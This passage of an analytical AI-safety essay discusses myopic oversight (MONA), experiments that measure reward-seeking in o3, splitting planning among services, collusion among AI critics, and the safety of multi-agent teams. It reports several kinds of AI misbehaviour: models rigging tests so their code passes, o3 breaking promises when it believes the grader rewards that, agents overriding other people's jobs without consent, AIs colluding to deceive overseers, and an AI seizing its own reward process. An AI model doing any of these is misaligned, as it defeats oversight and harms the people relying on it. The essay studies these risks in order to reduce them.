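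According to the MONA paper, the safest version has the overseer ask whether a step would help if the overseer had to finish the job. This rules out any plan the overseer couldn't carry out. The paper predicts that a looser version, in which the overseer estimates how useful the step will be if the AI continues, will be the right choice more often. People can often recognise a good step that they wouldn't have thought of, so a MONA system could become better than any human at a task. An overseer could also consult a prediction market, but the traders might notice a signal hidden in the loan summaries and correctly predict high returns without ever telling the overseer why. At the far extreme, an overseer who plays out the whole task in the real world and rewards the result is doing ordinary reinforcement learning.

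The drawback is that the system won't learn excellent strategies if nobody can see the point of them. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. They want the method ready for systems whose strategies people can't follow, but don't recommend it for current systems, where developers can still catch most cheating by monitoring.

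This is a serious limitation when searching for a decisive plan. If every plan that would work looks like that move, a MONA planner won't find one, and neither will a safely set quantilizer. Someone who agrees with Christiano that checking is much easier than inventing would expect a better result, because the overseer only has to see why each step helps.

MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, a model could write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for the overseer to judge and too small to do unacceptable damage. A planner that returns a complete decisive plan in one document takes only one step, so MONA gives no protection unless someone divides the planning into smaller steps.

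Ngo questioned short-sighted training on different grounds in 2020, arguing that a system may learn to pursue its own aims while it works, whatever horizon the training uses. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA offers no guarantee against this. It removes one reason training might produce long-range cheating, but a model could have picked up the tendency elsewhere, for instance from the character its developers gave it.

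### What reward for results has taught models so far

MONA guards against something that models might learn from training on results. There is now some evidence about what they do learn, because the leading developers are greatly increasing their use of reinforcement learning. It is hard to tell what a model has learned, though, because a model that pursues what its developers intend and one that pursues only a high score behave identically whenever the scoring is right.

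Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They work at Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, and at OpenAI. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained the copies on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader (the automated process that scores the model's work) preferred one style of code and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were the other way round. The measure is

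grader gap = how often the model uses a style when the grader wants it and users don't − how often it uses that style when users want it and the grader doesn't.

A model that follows the grader has a large positive gap. The researchers also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Across 14 programming evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour rose during training, though not equally in all. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the model wasn't just becoming more obedient to everyone.

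Quotation marks and loops are harmless things to disagree about, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then couldn't finish its task without it. These are the shares of cases in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
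| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's 87 percent was close to its rate of breaking the promise before it saw any documents, so the larger change was the fall to 9 percent. That fall shows that the model could keep a promise and did so mostly when it thought honesty would score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, reports a similar result on a task where the model had an incentive to falsify reports to a regulator.

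To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please a known party, and on short programming tasks the method identified the right party each time. They also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model that another group had trained to cheat on tests. Its gap on one of the coding styles rose from 33 to 86 points. A cheating version of another model, Kimi K2.5, changed far less.

The result doesn't hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 probably had much less of this training than o3, which could explain the difference, but so could many other things. Outright cheating also varies by model. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained models on four games with built-in loopholes, which the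 models often learned to exploit. But EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 programming problems and 26 kinds of exploit, reports that getting models to cheat through reinforcement learning was harder than expected. The gpt-oss models in that work carried cheating over from one problem to others much more readily than the Qwen 3 models, which tended not to.

### Why varied training may favour general strategies

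A possible explanation for the o3 result is that trying to please the grader works on every kind of task, while most tricks work on only one. *Physics of RL*, which uses a mathematical toy model, hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, proposes a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test explanations like this one quantitatively.

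Suppose each success doubles the weight of the strategy behind it, and a general strategy starts with a thousandth of the weight of any narrow trick. After 20 successes on one kind of task, both the general strategy and the trick for that task have doubled 20 times, so the general strategy still has a thousandth of the trick's weight. If the 20 successes are instead spread evenly over ten kinds of task, each with its own trick, each trick doubles only twice, but the general strategy still doubles 20 times. It ends up with about 260 times the weight of any one trick. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, too, enough variety can make up for a very low starting probability.

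The calculation assumes that success on one kind of task strengthens the general strategy on all the others, which may be only partly true in real training. It also favours any strategy that works on every kind of task, which would include "find out what these people want and do it", provided the grader rewards it reliably. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training might favour equally, and calls it far from certain that any of them will arise.

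### Planners trained on whether their plans succeed

Suppose developers now train a planner on results, strengthening whatever kinds of plan succeed. Even if they never reward harm itself, this could raise the harm rate much more than a single round of selection would. For the human teams, suppose again that a harmful plan is 20 times as likely to work as a harmless one each time it is tried. If the planner learns to imitate its successes, 2 percent of its plans are harmful after one round of training, 29 percent after two, and 89 percent after three.

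The compounding depends on plans succeeding partly by luck. If each plan either always works or never does, the first round removes all the failures, later rounds change nothing, and the share stays at 2 percent. Most real plans work some of the time, and training can also improve the harmless plans until harmful ones have little advantage.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this kind of side effect using the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is

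change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with success / average success.

In a toy system that was rewarded only for the quality of its actions, an unrewarded trait became more common if it tended to occur with quality and less common if it tended to occur without it. The equation tracked both changes closely. But training couldn't increase the trait if none of the available actions had it. This is a reason to remove harmful plans from the base distribution before training on results begins, as Carlsmith's refusals might.

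The same limit can block good behaviour. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested models that could keep using a key after it failed or switch to a hammer. On new problems, training on results closed 74 to 95 percent of the gap in reward between the untrained models and the best possible policy. But where the models rarely tried the hammer, training cut their already small chance of trying it by a quarter to a half. A planner that seldom stops to consult people might likewise learn to do so even less, even though consulting them would have been better.

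Models can generalise past this limit. In some of the training runs, the model learned a broad rule, to try the other tool after the usual one fails, and applied it even to decisions where it had almost never tried the hammer. Similarly, a planner that learned a rule like "when people object, find a way around them" on small business problems might still apply it to governments, even if every plan to overthrow a government had been removed from its training.

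A planner that has learned to please its grader will try to write plans that people like if they grade its plans before using them. This brings back the problem of plans chosen to win approval. Once a decisive plan is under way, there may be no grader left with power over the planner. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seekers to be least predictable in such situations, and mention that in the extreme one might try to take control of the reward process.

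These studies used programming tasks, simple games and toy systems. None trained a planner on large strategic plans and then measured how many of its successful plans were harmful, so the factor of 20 is still a made-up number. Researchers could test part of the question with Højmark and colleagues' method. They could give two copies of a planner opposite beliefs about whether the grader rewards plans that people can stop midway, ask both for plans to win a simulated contest between companies, and count how many of each copy's plans people could stop.

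## Whether splitting a search removes the danger or moves it

Short-sighted training helps only if somebody divides the planning into steps small enough to judge, and Drexler's services are small by design. But easy choices add up, as they did for the planner that built a plan in 20 mild steps, and together they can narrow things down as much as one very hard choice. Suppose a plan has ten parts, with eight equally likely options for each. That makes 8¹⁰ possible plans, or about a billion. Choosing one option in eight takes three bits of selection, so ten such choices take as many bits as picking one plan out of the billion:

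10 × log₂ 8 = log₂ 8¹⁰ = 30 bits.

The divided search also takes far less computation. Ten searchers with eight options each examine only 80 options in total, while one searcher comparing complete plans must examine about a billion. If selection strength were all that made a search dangerous, splitting the search would make the danger easier to produce.

### What splitting changes

The two searches may not return the same plan, because each of the ten searchers uses a standard that covers only its own part. If a plan's score is the sum of its parts' scores, the best parts make up the best plan, and splitting the search changes only how much work it takes. But parts usually interact. The best kitchen and the best staircase may not fit in the same house, and architects who each design one part won't find out until someone combines the drawings.

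Interactions between parts of a plan matter for safety because many of the steps that worry Yudkowsky, such as taking over more computers, help only later. As with MONA, a searcher that scores only its own part gives such a step no credit for that later benefit. It can still pick one by chance, and parts that are harmless on their own can combine into a harmful plan.

The incentive also returns if someone selects among finished plans. Suppose a company has its ten services produce 1,000 complete plans, simulates them all, and keeps the one most likely to succeed. That choice adds about ten bits of selection for anything that helps a whole plan succeed, including steps that none of the services had a reason to prefer.

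Splitting a search also lets people review the work before it is finished. Suppose a harmful plan needs three steps that each look bad on their own, and reviewers have a 40 percent chance of catching each one. If the checks are independent, all three steps get through about 22 percent of the time (0.6³). If reviewers see only the finished plan and have the same 40 percent chance of rejecting it, it gets through 60 percent of the time. The extra reviews don't help if every step looks fine by itself.

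Lastly, no part has to represent the final goal, as in the footbridge example. A system that doesn't know what a plan is for will find it hard to scheme on the plan's behalf, but also hard to notice that the plan is going wrong.

### Soares's dilemma

Soares, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), argues that proposals like Drexler's avoid the main problem. He expects AI systems to reach a point where their abilities suddenly extend to many new fields but their alignment doesn't. He calls this the sharp left turn. He discusses each proposal through an imagined conversation with its author, and warns that he has probably misunderstood some of the proposals.

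Soares imagines Drexler proposing "siloed services" and replies that either the services leave out whatever makes intelligence powerful, and are too weak to matter, or one of them contains enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem.

Human organisations suggest that splitting a search might avoid the danger. A company can design a modern computer chip that no single engineer could, so limited parts can produce something well beyond any of them. Soares could fairly reply that each of those engineers has general intelligence, and that somebody in the company understands what the chip is for. The example shows that people can divide hard work among general minds, but not that narrow systems would be enough.

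Soares also says that Drexler is trying to get around the hard problem by having people and narrow services carry out the pivotal act. That would be fine if it worked, but Soares doubts it will, because he expects somebody's undivided system to improve rapidly and end the world before people with divided systems can save it. Because this objection is about speed, it would still apply if splitting made AI perfectly safe.

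When a critic asked what weak systems could do to stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later, Drexler answered that they could still be excellent at engineering design, strategic planning and simulated attacks, as long as each task had limits on time and resources. He thought that would be enough to build his proposed early defences against hostile AI, which he described as "reinforcing the table and bolting it to the floor" rather than flipping it. A planning service with a week's budget fits his definition of a bounded service even if its task is to work out how to make the world safe from every hostile AI. Such a service would be working on the whole problem, and it could easily be the silo that worries Soares.

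Drexler's more direct reply is that Soares has confused the services model with a separate argument. According to that argument, people can safely use parts that are superintelligent and untrustworthy, provided the parts can't successfully conspire.

### Whether the parts would collude

Collusion here means that AI systems cooperate to deceive the people who rely on them. One system might propose a booby-trapped plan while the systems that should criticise it keep quiet. Drexler listed five conditions that make collusion easier and five that make it harder. A later version, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), adds a pair about communication.

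| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| A scheme that works even if some systems refuse | A scheme that fails unless every system joins |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories and opposed aims |
| Repeated decisions that all the systems can observe | One-off decisions that are mostly hidden from the others |
| Free communication | A few restricted channels |
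| Shared knowledge of all these conditions | Little shared knowledge of the situation |

Drexler argues that engineers have practical reasons to choose the right-hand column anyway. They get better answers by asking several different systems and having others look for mistakes, and more stable results from a fixed model that starts each problem with no memory of the last one. According to the 2025 essay, Minsky urged him to publish the idea around 1990.

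The number of systems matters less than how independent they are. If each of *n* critics has an independent chance *p* of exposing a conspiracy, then

chance that nobody exposes it = (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 20 critics each have an independent 20 percent chance of catching a conspiracy, it survives about 1 percent of the time. If the critics are copies of one model and all respond the same way, they are equivalent to one critic, and the conspiracy survives 80 percent of the time. With five copies each of four different models, it survives 41 percent of the time.

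Copies can be very hard to tell apart in practice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that had to divide their requests well to complete up to eight jobs. With one model, groups completed 6 jobs on average. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent in a group received a different number, but fell to 5.12 when all nine received the same number. Agents running on another model, Haiku, all made the same choice whatever numbers they received. The experiment tested how agents share work, not whether they deceive anyone, but it shows that a small difference in input can make copies act differently or can have no effect.

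A common objection to Drexler is that the systems would gain from colluding. Two AIs that want different things might still both prefer to deceive people and divide the gains rather than stay under human control. Only systems with exactly opposite aims would have nothing to gain from cooperating. Very capable systems might also predict one another's reasoning so well that they could cooperate without exchanging messages, in which case restricting their communication would not help much.

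Drexler considered this worst case in 2019 and answered that systems able to infer the existence of others like themselves from almost no evidence should also infer that there are systems unlike them, including competitors and hostile judges. They would then correctly conclude that collusion is risky. I think this depends on what the judges want. A judge that cares only about finding flaws in the current plan gains nothing from a share of the world next year, but one with long-range aims might keep quiet and wait. Drexler's argument is therefore strongest if some of the judges have limited aims, which developers can't yet verify reliably.

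Adding more systems can even increase the danger if a few of them are enough to carry out the scheme. Five systems can form ten groups of three, while 20 can form 1,140. Rulers who fear a coup sometimes keep their inner circle small for a similar reason.

Exposing a conspiracy is also harder than refusing to join it. If 19 systems call a plan sound and one calls it a trap, the dissenter needs to give people an explanation they can check. Critics that look for deception also have to know a lot about it, which conflicts with Drexler's older idea of keeping specialists ignorant of people and politics.

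Drexler complains that many researchers assume collusion is inevitable without giving an explicit argument. He says that dismissing a promising approach "calls for something like a theorem". He has a point, because the objections show how collusion might happen, not that it would happen under every arrangement. But a laboratory about to act on a decisive plan needs to know whether its own arrangement will prevent collusion, not just that some arrangement would.

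### Who puts the parts together

Even if the parts never collude, somebody has to decide what the parts are, what order they come in and how to combine the results. For the ten-part plan, somebody had to choose the ten questions before any service could answer them. Choosing them was also a search, which the 30 bits don't include.

If a person writes the breakdown, that person does the strategic part of the search. If only one breakdown in a million leads to a working plan, the person has to supply about 20 bits of selection before the services begin. The services may be much better than any human at chemistry or logistics, but the overall direction comes from someone with human motives and limits. This arrangement is reassuring if the person is trustworthy, but it confines the result to plans that a person could find.

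Good services would extend that range somewhat. A chemistry service might report that an apparently impossible material is easy to make, and the person might then see a strategy that nobody had considered. But the person still has to know what to ask, which was the difficulty in Wentworth's fusion generator story. People haven't yet found a decisive plan with the tools they have, so a laboratory that wants one will be tempted to let an AI break down the problem as well.

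An AI that divides the problem among services has to know the final goal, predict what each service will return, and compare possible sequences of tasks by their outcomes. Ngo's AI overseer does this, so it brings back the undivided search and delegates only the technical details. If the laboratory divides the overseer into services too, somebody has to divide that job. However many times the laboratory repeats this, a person or a system still has to consider the whole problem.

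Drexler's 2025 essay keeps the roles of his open agency design, which separates proposing, choosing and acting. This doesn't really divide the search for a plan, because a single model can still produce a complete proposal. If the model narrows a billion possible plans down to eight and an official picks one, the model has supplied about 27 bits of selection and the official three.

The official can still refuse all eight, which is a real power. Drexler doesn't think people need to understand how a model arrived at its proposals, because a plan has to name concrete actions that they can inspect. His design therefore depends heavily on people recognising a bad decisive plan when they read one, and Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether they can.

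Even when splitting a search only moves the danger to whoever joins the parts, it helps, because the laboratory then knows where to concentrate its checks. It can keep the system that writes the breakdown away from laboratories and bank accounts, read the breakdown, and compare it with those from other systems. This is easier than watching for trouble throughout a single system that does the planning, the chemistry and the purchasing.

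Some people worry that a large collection of services would turn itself into an agent to gain resources. Drexler calls this circular, since the collection would need an agent's goals before it had a reason to become one. That answers the worry, but a person could still connect the services into an agent on purpose, or a service could do so because somebody asked for the most effective way to run a project.

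### What happened when AI teams divided their work

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares single AI agents with teams of the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers asked for a program that would catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between saving money and catching more cases. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even a program that treated only 27 of those 28, the fewest that would meet the 95 percent target, would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

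In the single-agent version, one agent wrote the whole program. In the team version, an AI manager divided the work into eight modules and gave each to a different AI coder, and the coders could not message one another. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1.

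More capable models don't always have larger gaps. On a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. So a developer can't predict how safely a team will work from how its model behaves when working alone, or even from how the same team does on another task.

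Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for somebody else. The agents in these teams were not plotting. Mythos Preview teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference fell to 4 points when the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

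This adjustment doesn't prove cause and effect, because those behaviours were observed rather than assigned. On the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16 percent of the gap, and that share wasn't statistically significant.

Several obvious remedies didn't work reliably. Reviews by other agents didn't close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder to take responsibility for the whole system didn't close it either. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. With both measures in place, the Mythos Preview team caught more cases than the single agent, though catching more cases generally meant spending more on treatment.

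This remedy partly undoes the split, because the safety lead knows the final goal and can act on the whole system, which some advocates of splitting hoped to avoid. That seems worthwhile when the models' aims are mostly good, as they seemed to be here. But a safety lead with hidden aims would be the most dangerous member of the team. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only cooperative agents, all from Anthropic, so their results are weak evidence about whether Drexler's hostile critics would catch a conspiracy.

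Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied a different kind of division, in which each agent works for a different person. They ran 77 scenarios in four settings where people had to share something limited. In one, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. In another, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. The researchers compared a single agent that served everyone with a team that had one agent per person. For Claude Opus 5, the results in three of the settings were:

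| Setting | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent each, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Software release | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time, displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured one person's specific request about twice as often as the teams did.

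Agents in large teams often did very little. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66 percent of agents in groups of four acted on the computing budget, but only 10 percent did in groups of sixteen. The GPT and Qwen models were too forceful, stopping or shrinking other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did this. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. This is a small, mild example of Bensinger's worry that overriding other people makes a plan more successful.

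The results also suggest how Drexler's limits on communication might reduce performance. When Opus 5 agents sharing the computing budget couldn't send messages, their score fell from 30 percent to 7. At the clinic, agents without messages scored 81 percent, compared with about 70 for agents with them, probably because they could still read shared notes about the patients. Designers may be able to cut direct communication with little loss of performance when the parts have a common record to work from, but colluding systems could also communicate through that record.

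Which remedies worked depended on the setting. With the computing budget, a lead agent helped teams of every size, and when the lead had instructions to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than a single agent serving everyone. At the clinic, the strongest set of instructions about booking urgent patients raised Opus 5's success from 71 percent to 95. For group orders, putting one agent in charge of checkout made almost no difference, but a software rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages worked much better. On a rerun, 73 percent of failed Opus 5 orders succeeded with the rule, compared with about 46 percent without it.

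Someone has to have the authority to appoint a lead or impose a rule like this. Paliskara and colleagues point out that doing so won't always be possible when agents belonging to different people simply meet online. A laboratory can do it for its own services, but rival laboratories and governments would first have to agree on who is in charge.

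## How hard a decisive plan is, and what AI has done safely so far

Most ways of making a planner safer also make it weaker. A laboratory that caps a planner's search, splits the search into pieces or keeps the planner from learning about people has to ask whether the planner can still do anything decisive. In the 2021 dialogue between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Ngo kept proposing such limits. Yudkowsky replied that he could build "a very safe rock" if a rock could save the world, and he kept asking what anyone would do with the weakened system.

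### The safe-rock dilemma

Yudkowsky thinks there is a dilemma. A system too weak to be dangerous, such as the rock, is also too weak to stop other builders. He uses the one-line "go save the world" program to argue that if a plan that simple would work, somebody would already have carried it out. He concludes that any plan that still needs an AI must be hard to find, and that an AI strong enough to find it is strong enough to kill.

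Ngo suggested two plans that seemed less demanding. One was to monitor every AGI project so closely that the United States and China could work together without either fearing that the other was secretly racing. The other was to produce arguments or demonstrations frightening enough that world leaders would hold back progress. Yudkowsky considered monitoring safe but ineffective. He said that governments don't behave that way, that any version they would accept would fail once the know-how spread, and that the AI would contribute so little that people could try the plan today. He considered persuasion lethally dangerous, because arguments that strong would amount to superhuman manipulation, which he considers about the worst domain in which to align an AI.

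Ngo preferred to use early AGI for alignment research. Yudkowsky thought this was more dangerous than having it design nanomachines, since the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Companies have since used AI to write AI code, and AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. That work hasn't caused a catastrophe, but it hasn't solved alignment either, so it doesn't yet show a way out of the dilemma.

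The claim that somebody would already have carried out an easy plan works best when the hard part is thinking of the plan. Edward Jenner tested a smallpox vaccine in 1796, and vaccinating people until there are no cases left is a simple idea, but the disease persisted until the late 1970s. The campaign that ended it had Soviet and American support and a freeze-dried vaccine that survived hot climates. A plan may need cheaper tools or political agreement as well as a cleverer planner. Monitoring AI projects might be like that. A fairly modest AI that made it cheap to check what a data centre is running could help inspectors a lot without being able to outthink them.

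This reply is weakest on time. Eradicating smallpox took 184 years, but Yudkowsky's scenario allows only three months to two years. Ngo objected that the idea of a pivotal act "builds in doom by default", and expected people to use early AGI first to create wealth and make scientific advances. Yudkowsky expected less than five years between roughly human-level AGI and AGI that would destroy the world if somebody turned up its power.

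### Red cars, blue cars and theorem-provers

The dilemma depends on strong systems being dangerous even when their work is harmless. Yudkowsky explains why he expects this with an analogy to driving. A system that learns to drive a red car can also drive a blue one, because steering and braking don't depend on the paint. Similarly, he thinks a system that learns to design nanomachines will probably be close to one that can outwit people. These tasks look much less alike than driving two cars, but he thinks they draw on the same deep ways of solving problems.

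The analogy is about ability. Yudkowsky allows that builders might align a system so that it refuses to drive blue cars even though it can.

Part of Yudkowsky's evidence that abilities overlap in this way is that people can design cars, even though the human brain has areas for sight and movement but none for car design. He also points to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. In an earlier debate, the economist Robin Hanson had expected AI to need separate training in many fields, but GPT-3 generalised even more than Yudkowsky had argued it would. Ngo agreed that this was evidence against Hanson's view. But he also took GPT-3 as some evidence that reasoning can exist without the pursuit of goals, because it could reason a good deal without being much of an agent. He added that people lump abilities together when they don't know how each one works. Yudkowsky accepted that this happens,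 and said that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be too quick to assume that anything able to see could also hear.

Yudkowsky conceded the most about mathematics. He imagined aliens who promise to give us an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem about the prime factors of three whole numbers, two of which add up to the third. He thought people might be able to get that proof from a shallow system that had memorised huge numbers of proof patterns by practising on its own. An outer program, like the one that directs the search in the game-playing system AlphaZero, would choose which patterns to try. Such a system could plausibly be superhuman at proofs without being much of an agent. He wasn't sure it would work, but he would drop everything to pursue a pivotal act that required only proofs if anyone showed him one.

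Yudkowsky knew of no pivotal act for a theorem-prover, and he and Ngo worked out three ways in which science is harder to make safe than proof. People have to understand and judge a scientific result, while a computer can check a proof. A scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world, so an AI scientist has to model that world. And a scientist usually has to design experiments, which means searching for actions that have particular effects. Yudkowsky thought that an AI that only studied data it hadn't helped collect, such as old results from a particle collider, would be somewhere between a theorem-prover and an active scientist, but he couldn't think of a pivotal act for that system either.

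### Nine tasks and one argument

Ngo later turned the question into a list. Wentworth had argued, in *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, that most workable plans to cure cancer gather resources in ways that are bad for people. Ngo asked readers to replace "cure cancer" throughout with each of these:

- beat a chess grandmaster
- write a poem as good as Shakespeare's
- solve the Riemann hypothesis
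- found a billion-dollar company
- cure cancer
- found a ten-trillion-dollar company
- take over the United States
- solve the alignment problem
- take over the galaxy

The argument has the same structure for every task, but Ngo says it clearly fails for chess, very likely fails for the poem, and probably fails for the Riemann hypothesis. He is willing to accept it for the galaxy. Something other than its structure must therefore determine where it starts to hold, and he wants to know what that is for the tasks in between.

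One reader answered that safety depends mostly on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Chess is easy and isolated. The Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, so a safe system could probably solve it. Starting a billion-dollar company is hard and involves the world at every step, so it probably needs a dangerous system. This can be written as a comparison between two levels of ability. A safe system can do a task if

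ability the task needs < ability at which a system built for that task becomes dangerous.

Harder tasks require more capable systems. Tasks that involve people and the physical world also lower the level of ability at which a system becomes dangerous, because a system that is good at them has already learned much of what it would need to cause harm. Yudkowsky agrees that this level varies. He expects a theorem-prover to become dangerous at a higher level of ability than a system built for most profitable work, but he thinks every decisive task he can think of requires a system capable enough to be dangerous.

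Ngo liked the reader's answer but asked why danger should begin at that particular difficulty, rather than with the first AIs that can do tasks half as hard or ten times as hard. Nobody in the discussion could say. Another reader tried to narrow down the threshold using the example of the billion-dollar company. A specialised program might make the money by trading shares. But if the company has to sell a real product in a crowded industry, its AI has to outwit competitors, and that reader thought an AI that could do that would be close to outwitting people in general.

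Even a plan for winning at chess can involve the outside world if somebody words the request badly. One commenter imagined asking an oracle for the plan most likely to beat a particular grandmaster. The oracle suggests asking him how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realises that his opponent knows about his affair, and he loses. An ordinary chess program will never find this plan because its programmers gave it only legal moves to choose from. Its search is isolated from the world as much by the options people give it as by the game.

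Ngo accepted that a highly agentic system would win more reliably. But an AI can play extremely well without being highly agentic, so he saw no reason to be confident that training for very good play would produce such a system.

### A proof too long to read

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how they did it.

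Mathematicians had long ago proved a similar statement about function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One of those proofs, by Stepanov, builds a polynomial that has repeated zeros at the points being counted. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, counting repeats, so the degree limits the number of points. This method is hard to adapt to whole numbers because finding a repeated zero would involve something like differentiating a number.

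Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to a matching setting for the real problem. Those ideas led them to try imitating the repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum of length *X* over the primes and their powers, Claude proposed a chain of √*X* links, so a sum of length one million would need a thousand links. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

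The proof fits Ngo's guess that nobody would need a dangerous agent for this task, but it didn't come from the kind of system Yudkowsky had in mind when he made his concession. He imagined a shallow prover that knew only mathematics. Claude is a general model that also writes software and works as an agent, and Alpöge credits it with a surprising idea, not just a wide search. This matches the car analogy's prediction that a system able to do this could also do many other things.

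One of the readers who answered Ngo had expected a strong AI to gather resources before attacking a problem like this, unless the problem was already easy for it or it had enough resources to begin with. Claude may well have had enough, since it had a large AI company behind it. An earlier attempt, though only one case, is more informative because it shows what Claude did when it fell short of a very hard goal. In the summer of 2026, Jarred Sumner asked Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis. Claude couldn't prove it but came across a new result about the zeta function, which the hypothesis concerns. According to Anthropic, the model offered to write up what it had found and recommended that a human number theorist check it. The resulting paper, Claude (2026), lists the model as its author.

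Nobody has read the whole November proof. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide, which he describes as unfinished (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The guide still relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove.

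People could still trust the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they checked it. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Several independent programs then checked the proof itself. In case the proof had exploited a flaw in Lean's logic, two of these programs come with proofs that they can't accept a false argument. The checkers also worked from an inert copy, so any malicious code hidden in the original files couldn't run.

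Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, used Claude's programming agent to run the checks, and so did Rubinstein. But the verdict came from the checking programs, whose results don't depend on persuasion. The proof therefore shows that people can safely use an output they don't understand when they have an exact definition of success and a simple, trustworthy way to test for it. Neither exists for a decisive plan, and no library holds a vetted statement of what it would mean to make the world safe from catastrophic AI.

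The proof isn't a decisive plan either, since rival builders can carry on as before. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, worries instead about the method used to find it. He expects the method to make AI very good at anything that has a definite test, including making better AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent. That uranium isn't weapons-grade, but the same production line might soon produce uranium that is.

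Ngo had pointed out that humans took over the world long before they could prove the Riemann hypothesis, because evolution shaped them more for building civilisations than for mathematics. He hoped that AIs able to do groundbreaking science would instead be better at science than at taking over the world. AI has now proved the hypothesis and has not taken over the world. But another reader had already objected that what comes first isn't a reliable guide to ability, since humans may have been late to the proof partly because few of them were trying. Effort may also explain the order for AI, because companies have worked hard on AI mathematics and, as far as anyone knows, haven't asked their models to seize power.

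The result also shows how badly people can misjudge difficulty. In July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they expected one around 2035. Claude itself estimated a 0.05 percent chance of a proof within a 40-day window. If forecasters can be wrong by nine years about a famous and precisely stated problem, nobody should be confident about how hard a decisive plan is. It might be much easier than Yudkowsky thinks, or AI might be able to find one much sooner than a laboratory has planned for.

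One harmless success says little about the harm rate given success. After *n* successes without harm, and treating them as independent, the highest harm rate that is still consistent with the record at 95 percent confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

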